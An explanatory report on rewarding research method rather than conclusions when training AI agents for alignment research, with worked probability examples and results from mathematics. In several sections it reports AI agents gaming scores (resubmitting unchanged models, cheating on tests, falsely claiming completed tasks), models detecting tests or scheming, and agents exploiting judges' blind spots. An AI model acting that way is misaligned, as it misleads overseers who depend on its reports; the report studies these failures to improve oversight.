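# Rewarding sound research method when conclusions cannot be checked

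## What does it mean to reward the method instead of the conclusion?

Process supervision means training or judging a researcher, human or machine, by the quality of the steps in the work, whether or not anyone knows that the final answer is right. Outcome supervision is based only on the answer. The difference matters most for research whose answers nobody can check in time, or at all. Much of AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is like this. AI companies have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that plan experiments, write and run the code, read the results and write up what they found. Developers train these agents on scores, so what they choose to score largely determines how the agents do research.

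### How a reward shapes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If p(τ) is the probability that the model produces the attempt τ, and R(τ) is its reward, training increases the average reward, the sum of p(τ) × R(τ) over all possible attempts. For a research agent, τ is a trajectory, the full sequence of plans, searches, code, runs, results read, decisions and write-up.

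The training algorithm receives a reward but not the reasons for it. If an agent runs a careless experiment, happens to reach the right answer and earns a high reward, training strengthens the carelessness along with everything else in that trajectory. Training also strengthens whatever fooled the scorer, even if nobody intends it.

An outcome reward sets R(τ) from the final result alone, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward sets it from the quality of the steps. For example, a judge, either a human expert or another model, might score each step. R(τ) could then be the average score, or the lowest score on the reasoning that one faulty step can invalidate the whole attempt. Judges often use a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as "the comparison group had the same amount of training". Experimenters have compared the two rewards directly in mathematics,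 where the answers are known.

A judge of research cares mostly about method, meaning the choices about design, controls, data, analysis and the use of evidence that connect the question to the conclusion. A method is sound when the evidence, whatever it turns out to be, bears on the claim as the researcher says it does. Soundness in this sense doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a judge can in principle assess it without knowing the answer.

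Suppose a company has a chatbot that sometimes says things it has every reason to know are false. The company asks an AI agent to test whether extra training on 2,000 conversations in which the model admits a mistake makes it lie less. The agent trains one copy of the model on these conversations and a control copy on 2,000 ordinary ones. It checks that the model answers 500 questions truthfully when not under pressure, then asks both copies the same questions while pressing them to answer falsely. Because training involves chance, the agent repeats the whole experiment five times. The control copy lies on 30% of the questions and the other copy on 12%, and the agent reports that the extra training makes the model lie less.

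A judge with access to the agent's files can check whether the control copy got the same amount of training, whether any of the 500 questions also appear in the training data, and whether the agent ran the experiment five times and reported all five results or ran it twenty times and reported the best five. The judge can't check whether the model will lie to the public when it matters, which is what the company most wants to know.

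### Why conclusions go unchecked

Some research conclusions are easy to score. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings. A model splits the agent's conclusion and the published result into single claims and matches them up. The matches show what share of the agent's claims are correct and what share of the known findings the agent recovered. But this kind of benchmark needs a known result to grade against, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that one exists only because a human has already done the work. New research has no known result, and several things can prevent one from becoming available.

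The outcome may not be known until long after the reward is due. A thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects takes thirty years to score, but an agent in training needs its reward within hours or days. The same problem occurs over shorter periods. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as what it later found. An auditor rewarded for being right that "this model is safe to release" would have received the reward long before that misalignment was found.

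We may also never observe the outcome. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the sediment around them, but no one can go back and see when the tools were made. Similarly, nobody sees what a rejected policy would have done. In the honesty experiment, the company releases one version of its model and never learns how often the other version would have lied to the same people.

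Often researchers can see the outcome only through a proxy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this as normal in alignment research. Researchers work with honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, or probes of a model's internal workings, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the result about the model they care about. The 500 questions are this kind of proxy.

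Some outcomes are too dangerous to observe. The direct way to learn whether a very capable model would deceive its operators when deception could do serious harm is to give it the opportunity and watch, but no responsible developer will do that.

### Errors where reviewers do not look

Bowkis and colleagues consider how these obstacles affect a plan in which the present generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. People or agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate looks good, the new model goes into service and helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging anything, and argue that the assessment could still look convincing and be badly wrong.

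The argument starts from Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even though they can't define one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, which may well be true of deciding what an honesty test implies about a deployed model. Work that looks crisp can also involve fuzzy judgements. An agent that writes a test for bad behaviour, for instance, has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds.

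Training then acts on those flaws, because the agent loses reward for errors that reviewers catch but not for errors they miss. The errors they catch become rarer, and after enough training the remaining errors are mostly in places reviewers don't check. For example, suppose the reviewers of the honesty experiment always inspect the control and the data split but never read the wording of the 500 questions. The agent stops making mistakes with controls but keeps using question sets that happen to make the training change look better than it is, and this problem does not appear in the scores.

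Reviewers may also face mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so tips off the model being tested. They also cite developers' own figures from 2026 to show that errors already happen. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that reviewers can still catch most such failures fairly easily, but they worry about harder tasks.

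Correlated evidence is a separate problem that would remain even if every study were right within its stated uncertainty. If ten studies each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million when their errors are independent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they fail together is still about 20%. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to share assumptions too. This is a problem for process rewards because a judge who marks each study's method separately could give all ten good marks and miss the fault, which lies in how the studies relate to each other.

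Other sciences survive bad judgement because later work corrects it. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. On this argument, alignment can't safely rely on later correction, because an over-optimistic assessment leads people to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

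People who know that AI-written research contains errors can discount all of it, even if they can't say where the errors are. They would then update less on each paper, and the damage would be more lost productivity than false confidence. Careful laboratories will probably behave this way. But they would need to discount by roughly the right amount, which is hard to know when nobody has mapped the correlations among the errors.

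Bowkis and colleagues identify two approaches. One is to train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard tasks into parts that people can judge, and rewarding the steps of research is an example of this. The researchers think breaking up a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true in alignment research.

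### Where conclusions can be measured

Not all alignment research is out of reach. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work there is a crisp metric, and the question is whether it improved. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether an experiment was well run and whether the hypothesis fits the data, and he thinks the human record at answering such questions is fairly strong. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proof to lean on, so people evaluate it by thinking about it, with a much weaker record. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research under normal science and hopes that automating it will help people to evaluate the rest. (He also writes of "process-focused" evaluation, by which he means judging who or what produced a piece of work, such as the reputation of a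 textbook's writers. A process reward scores what the researcher did.)

The best recent evidence for the measurable part comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to fix ten alignment failures in smaller models, one at a time. One was deception, defined as stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressed, which is close to the lying in the honesty experiment above. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about thirty minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

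The score was an outcome reward in all but name, though it steered a search and did not train the agents. For each benchmark the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A method that moved a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, would close 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any factor is zero, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the gains carried over. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.

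Anthropic's summary reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and experienced human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average, over several runs, of the best method each run found, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, which they had no chance to test and revise. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was 20%. The researchers who ran the study decline to call this a direct comparison, and they note that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards.

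Chen and colleagues could measure outcomes, but they also checked each agent's method. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training, and the system froze that text before any results came in. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 trajectories and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. Under an outcome reward, a lucky resubmission looks the same as a real improvement, so telling them apart requires the record of the agent's steps.

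The researchers acknowledge substantial limits. They tested only failures that already had benchmarks, so the study doesn't cover rare or new ones, and they did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. The revised paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The first version said the verdict came from an objective benchmark instead of a fallible human, while the revision refers only to benchmarks and evaluations fixed in advance. Both versions cite Bowkis and colleagues and place their own task on the safe side of the line, so the two groups mostly agree about where the danger lies. They leave open how much of alignment research falls on each side, and this study can't settle that because the researchers chose its ten problems for being measurable.

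### The case for supervising process

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, published an essay making the general case for supervising a system's process. They describe a spectrum from optimising a whole system on its final results to building it from steps that people understand and supervising each step directly.

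They point out that people often trust a result without having seen similar results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. A programmer trusts an algorithm by reasoning about what each line does. Their research example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. The person defines the question precisely, searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discards those that weren't, and summarises the rest. Someone could supervise each of those steps without ever learning how iron affected that person.

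The essay gives two reasons to reward method instead of outcomes. First, it can be used for tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research. If AI learns only from outcomes, it will improve fastest at things with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and lag where society most needs help. Second, a system trained on outcome measures will eventually learn to game them, by corrupting the measurement if that is easier than doing the job. Rewarding method requires developers to split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which the essay calls the fundamental problem.

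Ought admits that process-based systems have a serious weakness. Developers can almost always score better on any single metric by training the whole system on it, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end beat structured ones. Ought hopes that process-based systems could still maintain themselves by rejecting changes that blur each component's purpose. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay asked why anyone running such a system would keep to that rule under commercial pressure to improve the final number. The question is fair, and the essay doesn't give a strong answer. The pressure should be weakest where no final number exists, which is the case this report covers.

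The examples also prove a little less than they seem to. People trust the telescope's modules and the dating of sediment because earlier engineers and geologists checked similar work against results. A judge who applies rules of method to a new kind of research is assuming that rules tested against results elsewhere will work there too.

### The plan, the execution and the inference

"Scoring the steps" is ambiguous because a judge can score at least three things in a piece of research, and a score for one is weak evidence about the others.

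| Object | What the judge reads | A fault the judge might find in the honesty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The design, apart from any result | The control copy gets less training than the changed copy |
| Execution | Code, logs and data files | Forty of the 500 test questions also sit in the training data |
| Inference | The results beside the written claim | The agent tested one small model and claims the change works on all models |

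A final result mixes the three together. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a failed run can go wrong at any of many choices, so the failure alone doesn't show which one was at fault. Success doesn't show that the choices were sound either, since a bad plan sometimes produces a true conclusion.

Researchers who evaluate AI agents have begun to divide an agent's work in similar ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) separates how an agent frames a solution, how it executes it, and how it uses feedback to decide what to do next. It scores every checkpoint with a verifier instead of relying on a judge's opinion, and it rates the agent's choice of direction by the best score so far. The scores are reproducible, but the method only works where a verifier exists. In alignment research the verifier is often a proxy, which has the problems already described.

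A written report is poor evidence of how well the research was carried out. *Into the Unknown* warns that a paper can read as sound even when nobody ran the experiments as described. To catch failures that don't show in the final report, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judge the complete execution log, the files the agent delivered, and the sealed true answer. One such failure is circular validation, in which an agent tests its idea on synthetic data and so confirms little beyond its own assumptions. The study attributes the judge's ability to detect these failures to the combination of all three sources. A judge of research with no known answer would have to rely on the log and the files.

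*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tries to reward the method instead of the conclusion. It uses the execution record to score how carefully an agent handles evidence, with no reference answer or task-specific rubric. It found that only 16 to 29% of the agents' claimed improvements were real. The agents did the work but then claimed more than it supported.

In the honesty experiment, the plan and the execution are close to crisp, and a competent judge could mark both with some confidence. The inference is harder to judge. A judge can insist that the agent claim only what it measured, which is that the changed copy of this model lied less often than the control on these questions and under this kind of pressure. If the agent does so, its method may be entirely sound, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model.

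## When are the steps easier to judge than the conclusion?

The company in the honesty experiment can't check whether its model will lie to the public, so it might ask a judge to mark the experiment instead. The marks are useful only if they carry information about the conclusion, and worth collecting only if a direct verdict on the conclusion would be less reliable. That depends on four conditions:

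1. The judge can check each step locally, by looking at that step and the few files it depends on.
2. Sound steps make a true conclusion more likely.
3. The steps the judge marks include the ones that decide the matter.
4. The record of the steps is true.

### How each condition can fail

A judge can check that the control copy got as much training as the changed copy by comparing two numbers in two logs. Other steps are harder to judge than they look. To decide whether it was reasonable for the agent to test honesty by pressing the model to answer falsely, a judge needs a view on how people actually press chatbots, which lies the company fears, and whether a model that lies in one way tends to lie in others. Forming those views means working through most of the original problem.

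The link between sound steps and true conclusions can be weak because careless studies also get the answer right. For example, a drop in lying from 30% to 12% is large enough that an agent that ran the experiment once, with a slightly mismatched control, would probably have seen it too. The link can also be weak because careful studies are wrong nearly as often as careless ones, when the answer depends on something outside the study. If models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, better controls and more repeats only measure more precisely how they behave during tests, and the company wanted to know how they behave the rest of the time.

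*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the reverse problem of how much a model learns about steps when it is rewarded only for results. The answer depends on how much doubt about success remains once we know which steps were correct. When a lot remains, results give little information about steps. This kind of information is symmetric, so the steps also give little information about the result.

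An agent that operates websites can carry out a task well and still not get the user what they asked for. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built an automatic scorer that marks both execution and outcome. On one benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 passed on execution in 63.5% of runs and on outcome in 39.9%, mainly because of obstacles outside its control, such as a login wall or a sold-out product.

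A judge can also mark every step correctly and still miss the most important one, because the agent never took it. Suppose the changed copy lies less under pressure mostly because it now refuses to answer. If the agent never counted refusals, the trajectory contains no faulty step to mark down. Rosset and colleagues faced a similar problem. They write each rubric from the task alone, since a model that writes and applies a rubric together tends to invent criteria that fit what the agent did. But no rubric written in advance lists every possible mistake, such as putting unrequested items in the basket, so they added a separate pass over the whole run to look for side effects.

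Finally, the record of the steps can be false. If the agent typed the numbers into the results file instead of computing them, the steps may look flawless, and careful reading won't reveal this unless the judge also has a log that the agent couldn't edit.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How often a judge is right about soundness depends on whether each step can be checked on its own, whether the checks cover the steps that decide the conclusion, and whether the record is accurate. The value of those judgments depends on how closely soundness is linked to truth. A small calculation with invented numbers separates the two effects.

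Suppose agents produce 1,000 studies, half of them sound. The conclusion is true in 80% of the sound studies and 40% of the unsound ones, so 400 + 200 = 600 conclusions are true, a base rate of 60%. A judge reads only the method and is right about it 78% of the time, for sound and unsound studies alike. Assume too that the judge is no more likely to pass a sound study when its conclusion happens to be true. By Bayes' rule, the share of passed studies that are sound is

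P(sound | passed) = (0.78 × 0.5) / (0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.5) = 0.78

and the share of passed studies with a true conclusion is

P(true | passed) = 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.40 = 0.712

The judge passes 390 sound studies and 110 unsound ones. Of these 500 studies, 356 have true conclusions (312 sound and 44 unsound). A company that believed only the passed studies would be right 71% of the time instead of 60%.

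Now compare a judge who ignores the method and rules directly on the conclusion, with accuracy a on true and false conclusions alike:

P(true | passed) = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4(1 − a))

This reaches 0.712 when a is about 0.62, so judging the method with 78% accuracy is worth the same as judging the conclusion with 62% accuracy. Judging the steps is therefore better only if they are much easier to judge than the conclusion. If the company's experts would be right 65% of the time when asked directly whether the extra training makes the model lie less, the company should just ask them.

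Judging the steps helps less when soundness has less effect on whether the conclusion is true. Suppose conclusions are true in 65% of sound studies and 55% of unsound ones, with everything else unchanged. The base rate is still 60%, but the share of true conclusions among passed studies is now 0.78 × 0.65 + 0.22 × 0.55 = 0.628, only 2.8 percentage points higher.

| | 80% sound, 40% unsound | 65% sound, 55% unsound |
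|---|---|---|
| True conclusions among all studies | 60% | 60% |
| Among studies passed by a method judge who is right 78% of the time | 71% | 63% |
| Accuracy a judge of conclusions needs to match that | 62% | 53% |
| Among studies passed by a perfect method judge | 80% | 65% |

When half the studies are sound, the gain is (accuracy − 0.5) × (truth rate of sound studies − truth rate of unsound ones). That is 0.28 × 0.40, or about 11 points, in the first case and 0.28 × 0.10, or about 3 points, in the second. Because the two factors multiply, a more accurate judge adds little when sound studies are only slightly more likely to be true than unsound ones. Researchers have measured both factors in some fields, and those measurements are better evidence than any example.

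The calculation leaves out the effects of training. Agents that learn from a judge's marks drift towards the errors the judge misses, so a judge who starts at 78% will probably get worse, as will a judge of conclusions. But training can also make the studies themselves better. If it raised the share of sound studies from 50% to 90%, then before anyone rejected a study, 76% of all conclusions would be true in the first case but only 64% in the second.

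### How errors add up over a long trajectory

The 78% above is for a whole study, but a process reward usually depends on many separate marks. Suppose a judge wrongly faults a sound step 2% of the time, the errors are independent, and one faulted step fails the study. A sound 50-step study then passes with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the judge fails 64% of such studies. It would fail 18% of sound studies with 10 steps and 98% with 200. To keep that rate at 5% for 50 steps, the judge could wrongly fault only about one sound step in a thousand. If the errors clustered in the same studies, fewer sound studies would fail.

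Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with real scorers in *E-valuator*. They had a model estimate an agent's chance of success after each step, and flagged the run if the estimate ever fell below a threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a threshold meant to flag at most 40% of successful runs flagged 60% of them. Their remedy was to set the threshold using the worst score in each successful run. To allow 5% false alarms, for example, they chose a threshold that only 5% of successful runs ever cross. They also replaced the raw score with a measure of how much more typical the sequence of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones. On the same questions, the new method flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones, while the raw scores had flagged 84% of failed ones.

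The method needs a few hundred past runs with known outcomes, but research with uncheckable conclusions has none. A developer could instead use runs that experts had marked sound or unsound, or otherwise sound runs with planted faults. The accuracy of the threshold would then depend on the accuracy of those labels.

Averaging the marks for each step avoids most false alarms but hides fatal faults. A 50-step study with 49 perfect steps and a useless control scores 0.98. The agent can raise the score to 0.99 by adding 50 trivial steps and doing them perfectly.

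*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared rules for combining step scores to spot failed runs. The scores measured how abnormal each step was, not how unsound it was. Taking the worst step was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. In arithmetic, a wrong answer made several steps mildly abnormal, and averaging the three worst steps worked better. On agent tasks, failure often came from a single step where the agent gave up, and the worst-step rule still worked well. The differences between rules were small, at most 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

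One serious fault can ruin a study, such as test questions leaking into the training data, but so can several small ones together, such as five slightly flattering choices. Weighting the steps by importance partly addresses this. Rosset and colleagues give each criterion a maximum number of points and divide the points earned by the points available. They also avoid deducting points twice for one mistake. An agent that loads the wrong control model should lose points for that, but not again for training it, testing it and comparing against it.

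For research, it probably makes sense to treat a short list of faults as fatal, weight the rest, and require a second judge to confirm any fatal fault. If two judges each wrongly fault 2% of sound steps and their errors are independent, both will fault the same sound step 0.04% of the time, and a sound 50-step study will fail by mistake about 2% of the time. Two copies of the same model won't make independent errors, though, and someone still has to know which steps are important enough for a fault in them to be fatal.

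### When the conclusion is easier to check

Some conclusions are so easy to check that there is no point in grading the steps that led to them. Anyone can verify a factorisation by multiplying the factors, and a security researcher can test a claimed exploit by running it against a copy of the program. Counterexamples can also be easy to check. Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers, and in 1966 Lander and Parkin published 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. They found it by computer search, but it would refute the conjecture just as well if they had guessed it.

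When a trustworthy checker can verify the conclusion, a process reward adds noise to a clean signal. *VeriGate* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, starts from the observation that outcome rewards are then reliable and hard to game, while models that score steps can be biased, and agents can learn to exploit them.

People may agree more about the conclusion than about the steps even when the conclusion is less clear-cut than this. Rosset and colleagues had at least two people mark each of 106 web runs, both for how well the agent had worked and for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 to 0.57 for the outcome and only 0.36 to 0.45 for the process. This is evidence against assuming that steps are easier to judge, but in these tasks the result was visible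 on the screen. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. After reading the automatic scorer's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

The conclusions that are easy to check are mostly claims that something exists, such as a factor of a number, a way into a system or an exception to a rule. A claim that nothing of the kind exists is usually much harder to check. If an agent reports that it looked for exploits and found none, the report is only as good as the search, so a judge has to look at the method. Alignment research contains both kinds of claim. No single transcript can establish that a model is honest, but one in which it lies under pressure refutes the claim that it never does, so an outcome reward suits agents that hunt for failures.

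### What splitting the work leaves over

Process rewards depend on splitting research into parts that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this works well. One AI model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the coder defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so a human judge now only has to look up a version number.

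In the honesty experiment, a judge can check separately whether the control got the same training, whether the test questions are new, and whether the agent reported every run. The harder question is how far a result on this test model applies to the model the company will deploy. That question can also be split, into whether the two models share an architecture, have similar training data and respond similarly to pressure. Each of those is easier to judge, but someone still has to decide how much each similarity counts, which is the original question again.

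Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing schemes for splitting work assume a person can give a clear and correct answer to every part. On questions like this one, experts may still disagree after the split. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were divided into many small pieces. Ought acknowledges that deciding how to split the task is itself one of the tasks. An agent that does its own splitting could put the hard judgement in a part that nobody grades.

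Splitting an argument into steps can also hide an error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates in which two people argued for different answers to a physics question before a human judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into "none below X" and "none above X". At least one of these must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could find the factors by repeating the split with different values of X, and nobody has managed to find them.

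A large argument can fail even when almost every step a judge checks is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument could fail only when 100 of the steps were wrong, the same 50 checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI also can't always write everything out in steps a person can judge, because the written version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

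Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, only assigns each part a probability. To win, the prover has to show that a particular probability is too high or too low. If the prover has buried a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to the parts, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. (They had to redefine one of those assumptions after an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.)

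If a debate is set up so that arguments lose when their conclusions would change with tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts, some correct arguments will lose too. Proponents of this rule think people should distrust such arguments anyway when the parts are imprecise human judgements. A judge of research can apply the same test without holding a debate. If a conclusion needs twenty independent judgement calls to be right, and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all twenty are right is only 36%. A study whose conclusion would survive a few wrong calls deserves a better mark, even if each of its steps looks no better.

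### Sound studies and a wrong verdict

Even if every study gets good marks, their combined conclusion remains uncertain, because studies that share an assumption can all fail at once. This matters even when the shared risk is small. Ten sound studies might each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with 5 of those 20 percentage points coming from a shared assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is in a test. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 5%.

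Comparing the studies two at a time might not reveal their dependence, because a group of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, as Bowkis and colleagues note. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time. Debate doesn't solve this, because most versions combine the parts of an argument by deduction, so that the conclusion is true if the parts are, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose dependence nobody has fully mapped.

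An assessor could combine the results more simply by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of work found. The score would be how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People could then check the small set properly. Bowkis and colleagues offer this as an idea for future research and report no trial of it.

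## What happened in mathematics, where the answers are known?

In school and competition mathematics the answers are known, so researchers can try rewarding final answers and rewarding individual steps, then check which led to better reasoning. DeepMind and OpenAI ran the best-known comparisons in 2022 and 2023. Rewarding final answers became the dominant method in 2025, but researchers went back to judging steps when they turned to proofs, which have no final answer to look up.

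### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. The final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model got wrong. The trace error is the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated it from 200 problems per model. The researchers kept the two apart because anyone can filter out a wrong answer, while bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to notice.

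One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Because 12 is correct, an outcome reward would give the solution full marks despite the false statement.

The team gave the outcome-based model five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained the process-based model on solutions written by people. Each model attempted a problem 96 times and chose among the attempts by majority vote or with the help of a second model that scored them. The team trained outcome scorers to predict whether the final answer would be right, and used human marks to train step scorers to judge whether the steps so far were correct.

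| Training | How the model chose among its attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then training against the outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
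| Human solutions, then training against the step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training produced about the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained model had faulty reasoning behind its right answers much more often (19.8% against 11.4%). These rates are noisy, and each is the average of a strict and a loose standard. If both annotators had to object, the rates were 7.9% and 4.8%. If one objection was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-trained model did worse under either standard. Outcome training also needed far less labelling, with one to four tokens (short chunks of text) per question, while the human solutions ran to hundreds.

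The outcome scorer learned only from final answers, yet its predictions matched the human marks on individual steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad steps can improve the outcome. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings, and an agent that ran the honesty experiment twenty times and reported only the best five runs would get a more impressive result.

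### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems. People marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

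The researchers used the labels to train a step scorer. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. For each test problem, a separate solver model wrote many solutions, the scorer picked one, and the researchers checked its final answer. The step scorer picked a solution with the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than majority voting, and the step scorer's lead widened as it had more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

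This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two scorers were trained on different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained small scorers on the same solutions. Those trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers also used the large scorer to judge each solution as a whole. Small scorers trained on these judgements did better than those trained on the answer key, because the answer key counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

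The result is narrower than its reputation suggests, because the team used step scores to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the solver on them. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI claimed as an alignment benefit that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That may be true, but this experiment couldn't show it, or what happens when a model learns to exploit the scorer's blind spots.

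The answer key also helped the researchers choose which solutions to label. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Without known answers, researchers can't pick out convincing wrong solutions as easily.

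### Outcome rewards take over

By 2025 developers had found that they could make a great deal of progress without step labels. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits most open progress in mathematical reasoning to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, especially after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers who had trained models with step scorers had seen only limited gains over outcome rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that using a step scorer means relying again on a learned judge, which models can game.

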